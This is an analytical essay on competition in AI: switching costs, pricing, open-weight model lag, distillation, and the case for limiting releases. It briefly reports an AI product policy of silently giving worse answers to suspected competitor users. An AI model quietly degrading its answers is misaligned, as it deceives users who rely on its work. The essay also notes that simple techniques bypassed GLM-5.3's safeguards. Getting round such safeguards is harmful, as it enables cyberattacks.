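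ChatGPT's record is evidence against a strong loop in which more users bring more data, and more data brings better answers. ChatGPT has had the most users since it launched in 2022, so OpenAI should have the most data about everyday chat and, if the loop were strong, the best-liked answers. Yet Anthropic's models rank above OpenAI's on Arena, although Claude gets about a fifth as many visits as ChatGPT. Google's lead fits the loop a little better, since Google has data from many other products.

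Data from businesses could matter more, because it records work that developers can't easily imitate. Narayanan and Kapur report in *Up the Stack* that companies have so far been wary of letting AI developers train on their documents or on records of how agents do their work. They point out that one willing company in each industry might be enough to start the loop. For example, a hospital that let a developer learn from its billing disputes would improve a product that the developer also sells to other hospitals.

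Stored memory makes an assistant better only for the user it is about. An assistant that knows someone's allergies, writing style and half-finished projects saves that person from explaining them again. So far this seems to be a modest barrier to switching for consumers. They can ask an assistant to write out what it remembers and paste the answer into a rival, though years of conversations are harder to move. Some people also grow attached to a model's personality. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in 2025, users protested until the company brought it back.

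Trying a rival costs most people nothing. Sensor Tower estimates that 13% of Claude's users pay for a subscription, the highest rate among the major assistants, so at least 87% of each major assistant's users pay nothing. Korinek and Vipra note that flat subscription fees discourage paying users from subscribing to more than one company's assistant, since someone who uses a second assistant only occasionally pays as much for it as a heavy user does.

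An episode in early 2026 gives some idea of how readily users switch AI suppliers. The US Department of Defense blacklisted Anthropic, and OpenAI announced a deal with the department. EMARKETER's *Gemini gains ground on ChatGPT with 25% US DAU share* reports that ChatGPT's uninstall rate tripled within a month and that Claude became the most downloaded iPhone app in the United States and Canada. Claude's web visits rose from 290 million in February to 614 million in March and kept rising afterwards. But ChatGPT's monthly visits stayed between 5.35 and 6.17 billion, as they had since mid-2025. Either only a small share of ChatGPT's users left, or many of those who took up Claude kept using both.

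Default placement played a large part in Google's hold on search, and Google and Microsoft can use it again for AI. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT's market share decline marks AI's shift from models to distribution* describes how Google has put Gemini into Search, Gmail, Chrome and Android, and Microsoft has put Copilot into Windows and its office software. Gemini's share of web visits rose fivefold to a peak of 28.6% in June 2026, then fell for four months in a row. Copilot's US visits roughly doubled in the spring of 2026, but two-thirds of the visitors left after a single page, and by October visits had fallen back to where they started. Momentic suspects that another Microsoft product was sending people there. If so, the default brought visitors but didn't keep them. Web visits don't include use inside Android or Microsoft Word, though, where defaults should matter most.

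Defaults may become stronger as models become more alike. A person has a reason to install another assistant if the one that came with their phone is poor, but not if it is about as good as ChatGPT.

### Why interchangeable models push prices down

Businesses have more at stake in choosing a supplier, and many compare prices closely. In July 2026 Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Akash Kapur, a fellow at Princeton and the think tank New America, argued that selling access to models will become a poor business. Their argument relies on Bertrand competition, in which firms sell identical products and buyers always choose the cheapest.

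Suppose two companies sell equally good models, and a million tokens cost each of them $1 to produce. If one charges $5, the other can charge $4.99 and win every customer. The first then has a reason to charge $4.98, and so on down to $1. Neither company gains by moving from that price, because it would lose all its customers if it charged more and lose money on every sale if it charged less. But at $1, sales cover only the cost of producing the tokens and leave nothing to pay for training.

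Real markets seldom get this far, but Narayanan and Kapur think AI meets the conditions unusually well. At least three companies have stayed at the frontier with similar models and similar costs, and public benchmarks let buyers compare the models. A data center can serve customers almost anywhere, unlike a railroad, which could be the only line through a valley. Collusion on price would be difficult because slightly weaker models are always available for less. Software that routes requests to any company's model has removed most of the trouble of switching.

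The argument changes if customers lose money by switching. Suppose a customer of the first company would lose $2 per million tokens by moving. The second company, selling at its cost of $1, can't attract that customer until the first charges more than $3. Each dollar of switching costs therefore lets a company charge up to a dollar more, so an AI company would want to create them.

Could the companies accept thin margins and rely on enormous sales? Narayanan and Kapur think not. They take estimates that the industry will invest $4 trillion to $8 trillion in AI infrastructure by the early 2030s, and assume that it must recover this from profits over five years at a net margin of 5%, better than most airlines manage. The calculation is

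$4 trillion ÷ 5 years ÷ 0.05 = $16 trillion a year

and twice that, $32 trillion, for the higher estimate. As they say, the larger figure is about a quarter of the world's GDP.

The calculation appears to count the investment twice, though its arithmetic is right. A net margin is what remains after all costs, including the cost of a data center, which accountants spread over the years of its use. A company that deducts $4 trillion over five years and still reports a 5% profit has already recovered the $4 trillion. With sales of $16 trillion a year, it would therefore earn the money back twice. If infrastructure took up half of revenue, sales of $1.6 trillion to $3.2 trillion a year would cover it. That is still at least 23 times Anthropic's current pace of about $68 billion a year, so the companies have good reason to want higher margins. But the numbers don't rule out high sales at low margins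 as firmly as Narayanan and Kapur suggest.

### Prices are not yet near cost

Anthropic's finances have been moving away from the Bertrand result. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports from the company's prospectus that it had revenue of $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion on serving its customers, or about 15 cents per dollar of revenue. The growth rates he gives imply that it spent about 88 cents per dollar a year earlier. Anthropic spent another $9.7 billion on computing for research, which prices under Bertrand competition would not cover. "Close to cost" was a fair description when Korinek and Vipra wrote in 2024, but it no longer fits Anthropic.

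List prices have fallen for some models and not others. OpenAI charged about $10 per million output tokens for GPT-4o in late 2024. In October 2026 it released GPT-6.1 Terra at $5, and Anthropic released Claude Haiku 5.5 at 50 cents. But an undated price comparison by Arena lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at $40 per million tokens and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 at $3.50. Claude Fable 5 is rated only six points higher, which means voters would prefer it about 51% of the time.

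Chat ratings don't capture everything that buyers want, or nobody would pay $40. Claude Fable may be much better at long programming jobs, or its customers may find it hard to leave. A chip shortage would also keep the price high, because a rival with no spare capacity gains nothing by undercutting. Narayanan and Kapur expect the shortage to pass. Their forecast also applies to a time when training runs no longer produce such rapid improvement, so high margins in 2026 don't refute it.

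In *Is Anthropic Making Money?*, the economist Brad DeLong doubts that anyone will make a great fortune from selling model services, because rivals can train cheaper models on a leader's outputs. He adds that Amazon, Facebook, Google and Microsoft are spending heavily to keep any new giant from emerging. If so, some prices may stay low because a company with other income can afford to charge less, and those prices could rise again once the newcomers had gone.

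### From models to digital workers

Narayanan and Kapur see two ways for a company to escape this kind of competition. It can monopolize the frontier, which they consider unlikely, or sell something customers can't easily replace. They base this on six older industries that needed heavy investment and on business software, where companies have kept gross margins of 75% or more for decades.

AI companies have already begun to move beyond selling access to models. ChatGPT has long brought in most of OpenAI's revenue, and Anthropic has its programming tool, Claude Code. AI companies also offer products that search a customer's own documents, and engineers who rebuild a customer's procedures around AI. The furthest step is the "digital worker," an agent that a business treats as a member of staff. Narayanan and Kapur think Claude Tag, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, may be the first such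 release from a major AI company.

A digital worker could be hard to replace even if the model inside it is not. Suppose that over two years of working with every team in a furniture company, an agent has learned which supplier ships late, who can approve a refund and why the company stopped making a certain chair. Perhaps nobody has written these things down. A competitor's agent might be cheaper and just as intelligent, but it would start without this knowledge. Narayanan and Kapur call the result "a digital employee that effectively cannot be fired," unless someone has arranged for the knowledge to be transferable to another agent.

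They give several reasons why this may not happen. Established software companies such as Salesforce and SAP hold much of the data and do not want to hand it over. Open standards could keep the layer that connects agents to a company's systems easy to replace, and the Model Context Protocol already does some of this. Large customers can insist on portability before they sign, and they may resist digital workers more than any other product because so much depends on those workers.

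Better AI could also weaken lock-in. A capable agent could read two years of a company's messages and records in a day, while a new human manager needs months to learn how the company works. Switching would then depend mostly on whether the old supplier had kept those records in a form the customer could take away, and a contract or law can require this.

Employees' habits can also keep a company with its AI supplier, though less obviously. People who work with one company's agents get good at directing those agents, and they may also forget how to do the work themselves. Narayanan and Kapur treat both as barriers to leaving, but the first makes people depend on a particular supplier, while the second makes them depend on AI in general. An accountant who has forgotten how to prepare a tax return needs some AI, but not necessarily the one she uses now.

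Software developers are less tied to one supplier than one might expect. In 2024 Korinek and Vipra thought that custom versions of ChatGPT might be the first step toward making it a platform. Outsiders had by then built more than a hundred thousand of them, but Narayanan and Kapur consider OpenAI's store for them unsuccessful. Fradkin's study of the OpenRouter marketplace found that applications commonly use several models at once. A developer who changes models still has to rewrite instructions and repeat tests, but one who already uses several has done most of that work.

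### How firmly business customers are attached

Anthropic's prospectus is the best evidence on business customers, and it suggests that the company has little power to keep them. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many of its contracts let them cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has been offering discounts to customers that commit to minimum spending over several years. By June it had about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to come, according to Kahn, less than two months of revenue at its third-quarter pace.

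An AI developer does not always control the relationship with the businesses that use its models. *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026) reports that 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through cloud providers, chiefly Amazon and Google. Those companies also sell their own models. A business may therefore be tied more closely to its cloud provider than to the developer of the model it uses there.

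Net revenue retention can be high even when many customers leave, so a high figure does not by itself show loyalty. The company's was about 900%, according to Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies. Customers from a year earlier, taken together, were spending nine times as much as before. The figure would be the same if half of them had left and the rest were spending 18 times as much.

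Changes in market position are stronger evidence. In April 2026 Anthropic passed OpenAI in the number of business customers for the first time, according to data from the payments company Ramp cited in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Its revenue growth then slowed to 45% in the third quarter, after revenue had more than doubled in the second. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks this was mainly because customers disliked several of Anthropic's models and were impressed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, though he also mentions a possible seasonal dip. If he's right, businesses shift their spending within months when a better model appears. According to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), some were also considering cheaper models for part of their work, which suggests that they choose a supplier task by task.

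### Search, or a market with changing leaders

So far, market shares have been much less stable in AI than in search. Google's share of search traffic has moved by about four percentage points since 2015, while ChatGPT's share of chatbot visits fell by 25 points between May 2025 and May 2026. The leading AI supplier to businesses has also changed. ChatGPT still leads among consumers, with more web visits than its six main rivals combined.

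The search market of the 1990s is a closer match. AltaVista opened in 1995, and four years later Google was still a small newcomer. ChatGPT is now four years old, so the turnover in AI doesn't show that the market will never settle. But the forces that could settle it seem weaker than they were in search. User data hasn't given ChatGPT the answers people like best, and default placement has a mixed record.

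Business software suggests another outcome, in which AI suppliers gain power over their existing customers without dominating the market. In Goldstein and Salib's imagined industry of four equal companies, a hospital could switch from one supplier to another. But if the suppliers' digital workers held knowledge that customers couldn't take elsewhere, the four might still compete hard for new customers, while each could raise prices or change its terms for existing ones, much as a monopolist could. Market shares would not reveal this, so a regulator would have to look at what happens after a price increase, particularly how many long-standing customers leave.

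## How fast open-weight models spread, and what spreads with them

A customer who can't easily leave an AI supplier may still be able to fall back on open-weight models, because anyone who has downloaded one can keep using it whatever its developer does next. Google's search engine and Facebook had no equivalent. Open-weight models are therefore the strongest evidence that AI will not end up controlled by a few organizations, but they spread power only if they are good enough to use and somebody keeps making new ones.

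### How far behind they are

To measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, researchers usually take an open-weight model's score and look up when a closed model first scored as high. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) does this with an index of general ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323 points and was 177 days behind. Raschka counted only models the public could use, and the leading developers may have had private models at these levels sooner.

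A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4.

The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, compared models on an index of cyber skills in October 2026. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier.

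The kind of test also matters within a single field. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, on 70 short tasks that each required a specific skill, such as finding a flaw in a program. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the model did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. AISI also tested it in a simulated corporate network, where a complete attack requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. There it got only as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks.

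Another reason the figures differ is that developers can prepare for public tests. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post from earlier in 2026, used 17 benchmarks to measure how long after a closed model first passed a given score an open model did the same. The lag was four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months on private ones. Researchers use outside hosts to keep private questions from Chinese developers, and a badly configured host can make a model perform worse, which may explain some of the difference. But the private results are probably the better guide to the lag on unfamiliar work.

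Trends in the lag are even less certain than its size. In June 2026, Dborin (*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, 2026) fitted a line to the shrinking lag on Artificial Analysis's main index and found that it would reach zero on December 3. Dborin didn't take this very seriously, because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed just under five months over the same period. On December 3, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days.

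### What a lag in months hides

Three months is a short time, but it can hide a large difference in ability when models improve quickly. Suppose the length of task that the best models can complete doubles every *D* months, and open-weight models are *L* months behind. Closed models can then complete tasks that are

2^(*L*/*D*)

times as long. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a report from the maker of the Firefox browser, estimated a lag of 4.4 months and a doubling time of 5.5 months for closed models. That gives a ratio of 1.74, so when a closed model can handle a 12-hour job, an open-weight model can handle one of about seven hours. If the doubling time halved and the lag stayed the same, the ratio would rise to about three.

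A customer with a ten-hour job would therefore need the closed model. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, describes them as being in "perpetual catch-up" because closed models are repeatedly the first to handle such tasks.

The gap also varies by type of work. Mozilla reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 placed first in a website-building contest where developers vote without knowing which model they are judging. But Claude Fable 5 led it by 92 points on a test of professional work. Under the chess rating formula that Arena uses, that lead means graders would prefer Claude's work about 63% of the time.

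Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, think open models' lag moves in cycles. A leading developer finds a new way to improve models and jumps ahead, then others work out the method and catch up. OpenAI did this in September 2024 with o1-preview, which reasoned at length before answering, and DeepSeek took 8.5 months to match it. The next cycle began with models that could carry out long programming jobs on their own, and this time Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months.

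Cloutier and colleagues conclude from only three cycles that the catch-up time halves with each one, but the LessWrong post found that the lag had been growing since January 2025. Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Claude Fable for their own daily work, although Kimi K3 beats it on the tests they chose.

All these methods measure how long open-weight models took to match earlier closed models. A customer deciding whether to wait wants to know how long open-weight models will take to match today's best closed ones. If the leading developers have just made an unusual breakthrough, the wait could be much longer than last time.

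### Availability and use

Even a good open-weight model disperses little power if hardly anyone uses it. Wheeler, writing for Brookings, cited a finding that closed models take about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue, which he attributed to lock-in. The figures come from *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025), for which Frank Nagle of MIT and Daniel Yue of Georgia Tech collected daily records from the OpenRouter marketplace between May and September 2025. They estimated revenue by multiplying each model's token count by its price. Open models processed 20.67% of the tokens but earned 4.18% of the estimated revenue, because they cost about a sixth as much per token as closed models.

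Nagle and Yue then matched the models to their benchmark scores. Open models averaged about 90% of closed models' performance on a test of PhD-level science. Many customers were paying for a closed model even though an open one was cheaper and better on the benchmarks. If all of them had switched, the average price would have fallen by more than 70%.

These customers may have been locked in, as Wheeler thinks, but Nagle and Yue couldn't separate switching costs from trust in a brand, lack of information or reluctance to use foreign models. In *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, Eastwood reports another possible reason from Nagle, which is that some companies wrongly believe using an open model makes their data public.

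The OpenRouter data cover just under 1% of the market for access to models. They leave out chatbots such as ChatGPT, where closed models dominate, and models that people run on their own machines, which are all open. Nagle and Yue think OpenRouter's customers are more willing than most to try open models, so open models' share elsewhere was probably even lower.

In August 2026, according to Mozilla, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter by tokens were open-weight, and seven of those eight were Chinese. Asplund's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* reports that Chinese open models grew from a small share of use on the platform in March to more than half by the summer. Use of open models appears to be growing elsewhere too. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day in August, twice the volume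 OpenAI's API was processing at the end of March.

Revenue has probably shifted to open models much less than token use has. If open models handled half the tokens at the relative price Nagle and Yue found, they would earn only about 14% of the revenue. Closed developers can therefore keep most of the revenue that pays for new models even if open models handle most of the tokens.

The change also weakens Wheeler's explanation, at least for OpenRouter, because customers who were locked in during 2025 could not have moved this quickly in 2026. But OpenRouter makes switching unusually easy, and larger companies have more to rebuild when they switch. In a survey of developers that Mozilla commissioned, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, but projects with open models were 12 percentage points less likely to reach production. Respondents complained most often about the cost of computing,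 followed by security and maintenance.

### What a downloaded model gives its holder

Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without sending any data to its developer. A hospital can use one on patient records without the records leaving the building, and a farmer in East Africa can photograph a diseased cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a small model on a phone with no signal. Users can also train the model further on their own data. CSET's *The Use of Open Models in Research* found that researchers do this to study how new data changes a model's behavior, whereas those using closed models can do little except send prompts and read the answers.

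The downloaded model also stays the same, so its holder isn't exposed to changes like the ones OpenAI made to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

Running an open-weight model still takes computing power, and the best ones need a lot. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, which take up 1,100 gigabytes at one byte each. An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so it takes 14 of them just to load the model. At $2 to $3 an hour for each chip, that costs $20,000 to $30,000 a month. A medium-sized company can afford this but a household can't, though smaller models run on much less. Mozilla found that the best model for a single graphics chip scored 23 points below the leader on Artificial Analysis's index.

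Most people will therefore use the best open-weight models through a host. Hosting is still less concentrated than the market for any one closed model. Nagle and Yue counted 16 companies that offered DeepSeek-V3 through OpenRouter, while only OpenAI and Microsoft offered GPT-5. If one host raises its prices, customers can get the same model from another. But the hosts all need chips, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the AI computing power shipped since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

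### Why volunteers can't build the next one

Having a model's weights also doesn't enable someone to make a better model from scratch. This is the biggest difference between open-weight models and the open-source software that helped keep the web open. In 1995 a small group of website operators began pooling their fixes to an abandoned web server program. They called the result Apache, and within about a year it was the most popular web server on the internet. Each volunteer could read the code, fix one fault in an evening and send the fix to everybody else. The program improved through thousands of these small contributions, which didn't require much more than an ordinary computer.

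Nobody can read a model's parameters the way a programmer reads code, so Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, distinguishes open weights from open source, which also includes the training data and code. Mozilla examined sixteen notable releases and found that none included all the information about training data that the accepted definition of open source requires. Exceptions include the OLMo models from the research institute Ai2 and a Swiss model trained on public supercomputers. But even with the training data and code, volunteers would need a large computing budget to train a model. They can adapt an existing model to a new language or task, but these adaptations don't combine into the next frontier model the way volunteers' fixes combined into a better Apache.

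Free software didn't stop the web from consolidating. Google and Facebook built their services on Linux, a free operating system, which saved them money, and their competitors could do the same. If open-weight models work the same way, model developers may lose some power, while the companies with the most customers or the most chips get a cheaper input.

### Who releases models, and why

The future of open-weight models depends on the companies that pay to train them, since volunteers can't replace those companies. The leading companies are now mostly Chinese, chiefly Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. In the United States, Meta led the way with Llama in 2023, and OpenAI, Google and Amazon have all released open-weight models since.

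A company that releases its model's weights gives up much of the income that a closed developer can earn. *Economic Incentives of Open Source Foundation Models* points out that a closed developer can charge for API use, subscriptions and customized versions. Giving this up makes sense for a company that earns its money elsewhere. In a July 2024 letter, which Lambert's *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List* (2026) calls one of the clearest explanations of the strategy, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta did not make its living by selling access to models and did not want to depend on a competitor's closed system, as it had depended on Apple's. For a cloud company such as Amazon, a free model can also create demand for the computers that run it.

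A developer that trails the leaders and has few paying customers gives up little revenue by releasing its weights, and it gains attention and users. For a Chinese developer, the release also eases one of foreign customers' main worries, because they can run the model in their own countries instead of sending their data to China.

Either motive can fade as a company becomes more successful. In April 2026, Meta released Muse Spark only through an API. Alibaba did the same with Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus, although it had released the weights of many earlier models. Epoch AI lists all three as models whose weights the public can't download. DeepSeek kept its models open but raised its prices in August 2026, by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6 for output. Mozilla calls this the first increase in the list price of an open model. Other hosts can undercut DeepSeek on the models it has already released, so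 a company that wants to charge more has a reason to keep its next model closed.

Developers have moved both toward and away from open weights. Mozilla also reports that a major American developer returned to open weights in the summer of 2026, and Ergo followed in December. But each company decided for itself, and the supply of the best open-weight models could shrink quickly if three or four changed their minds.

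### Learning from the leader's answers

Followers can keep up partly through distillation, which means sending a stronger model many questions and training their own model to produce similar answers. They pay for the answers but not for the work of discovering how to produce them, which the leader has already funded. A million answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost $80,000 at $40 per million tokens, the price Arena listed for Claude Fable 5. Followers still have to pay for a base model and for the training.

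In an advisory of September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Reuters reported in November that one American official considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had come closer to the frontier, while two people who knew the Chinese developers thought other causes mattered as well. Cloutier and colleagues also treat distillation as one of several ways a method can leak.

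If the American official is right, open-weight models are less independent than they seem, because a follower can distill only the models the leader lets it use. Leaders could widen their lead by selling their best models to fewer customers or by blocking suspicious accounts. Anthropic went further with a policy under which its product might silently give worse answers to users who appeared to be training a competing system. Konwinski writes in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers objected.

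### Should governments limit release?

Nobody can withdraw open-weight models once they are released, which makes them valuable to their holders but is also the basis of the case for limits. A company that runs a closed model can watch for misuse, ban attackers and repair failed safeguards. AISI explains that a developer permanently loses these options once it publishes the weights. The model may still be trained to refuse harmful requests, but someone who holds the weights can often undo that training easily.

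GLM-5.3 is the clearest example so far. Z.ai postponed the release of its weights for safety reasons, which a researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI believed was a first for a Chinese developer, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). The company said it had added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained it to reject malicious tasks. But screening and monitoring protect only the copies that Z.ai runs itself. In simulated tests by Anthropic, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

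Anthropic competes with Z.ai and gains if customers distrust open models, so independent evidence is more valuable here. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a controlled test with the Firefox browser. Mozilla adds security fixes to Firefox's public code some time before the update reaches users. GLM-5.3 used these fixes to identify the flaws and wrote working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. A criminal with the same model could have used such an attack while most users were still unprotected.

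The lag gives defenders time to prepare. Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected defenders in April 2026, and they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before GLM-5.3 came out in August. A limit on open releases would extend that head start. But defenders can use open models too, and many defenders could not get access to Mythos.

One country also probably could not enforce such a limit. An American ban would not bind Chinese developers or erase the copies people already have. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) argues that governments can no longer keep these abilities from malicious users and should help organizations defend themselves. According to Mozilla, the US government considered a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

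A ban that the main countries agreed on would have more effect, even with all the old copies still in circulation. Mozilla estimates that closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones can. If nobody released a new open-weight model for a year, open models would be 16.4 months behind, and closed models would handle tasks about eight times as long. People could still fall back on the old open models, but those would soon be useless for the most valuable work.

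Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons, but he doesn't think a few companies should therefore control access to it. He says those companies would then decide who may work on the most advanced AI and what research is allowed, and he cites Anthropic's policy on competing systems as an example. He objects less to the policy than to Anthropic's assumption that the decision was its to make. He also thinks secrecy makes AI less safe, because aviation and medicine became safer when outsiders could find mistakes and challenge the people in charge.

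Konwinski writes that telephone and computer companies had every reason to build closed networks, and that the internet stayed open because people such as Vinton Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee made particular choices at critical moments. In Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over*, a researcher who works on AI safety at OpenAI worries more about the economics. Hobbyists who disliked IBM's huge machines in the 1970s hoped for small, cheap computers and got them. AI is moving in the opposite direction, because developers use ever larger data centers to make models more capable. The researcher still opposes central control, arguing that governments have often used real threats to take away more freedom than safety required.

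These arguments are stronger against permanent control by a few companies than against a delay for one dangerous model. Most of the benefits of open weights, such as privacy and protection from price increases, don't require a model that can attack a browser. A government could restrict the release of only those models that test above some threshold for cyber or biological ability. But general ability and dangerous ability tend to grow together, so the restriction might soon cover every model worth having. The leading closed developers would also have the most expertise in setting the threshold and the most to gain from a low one.

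Konwinski argues for openness within limits. He proposes a "research commons," in which universities, companies and governments would pool money and computing power so that scientists could work near the frontier without joining a private laboratory. It could let outsiders study a dangerous model without publishing its weights. The commons would still control who gets access, but it would have less reason than a private laboratory to exclude competitors. Konwinski admits that it could not match the largest companies' budgets. Unless someone pays for it anyway, the best open-weight models will keep coming from companies that can stop releasing them when doing so no longer suits their business.

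## A medium for communication and a capability for doing work

AI models, whether open or closed, do work that people used to do, such as writing a program or checking a contract, whereas the internet mostly made it cheaper for people to reach each other. The internet may therefore be the wrong kind of precedent, because AI could shift power in ways that a communication network can't, regardless of market shares.

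The difference matters because the owner of a medium needs other people to use it. Facebook, for example, would be worth little if its users stopped posting. But a company with a capable AI model can use it to do work even if it has no customers.

### Search, recommendations and payroll

The line between a medium and a capability is blurry, though. In the 1990s Yahoo paid people to sort websites into a directory, and Google then ranked pages with software instead. Amazon employed editors to choose which books to feature, then gave much of that job to software that drew on customers' purchases. But a search engine needs pages that other people have written, and a recommendation system needs customers' choices to learn from, so neither is much use on its own.

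Cloud software is a harder case for the objection. A payroll program calculates wages and taxes as a clerk once did, and it is useful to a company even if no other company has it. AI also sometimes acts as a medium, as when it translates between two people who share no language.

Software in the internet era could do work too, but each program did a narrow range of it. A payroll program can't negotiate with a supplier or design a poster. AI models cover far more kinds of work, though they don't do all of it well. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards they apply to people. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. In an earlier, smaller trial, AI had failed every task.

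The objection is therefore partly right. The internet's history can still help us forecast who will supply AI, but it is less useful for predicting what an owner could do with such a general capability. The owner might run distant branches from headquarters, speed up its own research, or do without people whose cooperation it used to need.

### When headquarters knows what the local manager knows

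In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could run an economy well, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among millions of people. A shipping agent may know that a ship is about to sail half empty, but the ship would be gone by the time a ministry found out. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens this case for leaving decisions to the person on the spot.

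The model has two local managers and a headquarters, like a chain with two cafés. The managers can put effort into learning what their neighborhoods like to eat, but nobody can write a contract that specifies this effort, so they negotiate with headquarters afterwards over how to divide the proceeds. A manager who owns her ovens can still run the café if the negotiations fail. That gets her a larger share and gives her more reason to make the effort.

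Two numbers determine who should own the ovens.

- **λ** (lambda) is the gain from coordination. It is the factor by which extra effort becomes more valuable when headquarters directs both cafés instead of one. If λ is 1, there is no gain.
- **α** (alpha) is what a manager can achieve alone. It is the value of her extra effort when she runs her café without headquarters, as a share of its value when she works with headquarters. It lies between 0 and 1.

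The model divides the proceeds by the Shapley value, a standard rule in game theory that gives each party the average of what it adds across all the orders in which the three could arrive. In three of the six possible orders, a given manager arrives before headquarters and is on her own, because the model doesn't allow the two managers to team up without it. In one order, she joins headquarters before the other manager arrives. In the remaining two, she arrives last, and ownership makes no difference.

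Let the value of her extra effort be 1 when she works with headquarters and only her own café. Leaving out the part that is the same either way, her reward for that effort is

local ownership: 1/6 + α/2

central ownership: λ/6

The second is larger when λ > 1 + 3α. But headquarters gets the coordination gain only if it can use the other café without the other manager, and for that it needs what she knows. While her knowledge can't be transferred, the λ drops out and central ownership gives only 1/6. With α = 0.2 and λ = 2, the rewards are:

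| | Local ownership | Central ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge cannot be transferred | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Knowledge can be transferred | 0.27 | 0.33 |

So the managers should own the ovens as long as their knowledge stays in their heads. If AI can extract that knowledge from sales records and conversations and pass it to headquarters, central ownership becomes better, because 2 is greater than 1 + (3 × 0.2), or 1.6.

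The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If λ were 1.5, a manager's reward under central ownership would be 0.25, slightly below the 0.27 she gets as an owner, so she would make a little less effort. But headquarters has more reason to invest when it owns everything, and that could outweigh the loss from her reduced effort.

Headquarters must also be able to handle all this information. With *N* identical cafés, of which it can process *K*, the condition becomes

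λ > (*N* ÷ *K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

With ten cafés and the same α and λ as before, central ownership is sure to be better once headquarters can process seven of them. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to keep raising the number headquarters can process, because models can process more information at once and retrieve what is relevant from very large records.

### What retailing suggests

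Their evidence comes mostly from retail, and much of it predates modern AI. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies built a computer system to tell each store when to mix dough, which cookies to bake and when to hand out free samples. Its co-founder, Debbi Fields, said, "We have removed the decision-making process from the store level." Walmart connected its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and its central buyers came to decide what each store would stock. Between 1977 and 2007 the share of US retail sales made by single-store businesses fell from roughly half to a third. The four largest retailers' share has risen from under 15% in the 1970s to more than 40%.

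These cases support the theory, but they also weaken the claim that a medium can't do this, because Walmart's headquarters learned what was on the shelves through a communication network. AI could extend the method to knowledge that nobody has typed into a computer, such as how a good salesperson calms an angry customer. The national figures are weaker evidence, since big chains also grew by bargaining for lower prices from suppliers. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig caution that past trends may not predict the effects of more powerful AI.

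Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also describe several forces that favor local control. People still handle rare cases and read faces better than machines do. Even if AI made every decision, some would have to be made locally because of distance, since a radio signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars. Laws can block mergers or require a human to decide, and many people would want a human judge even if a machine were as good. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect such cases to make up a shrinking share of the economy, though they allow that local decisions may work better in periods of upheaval.

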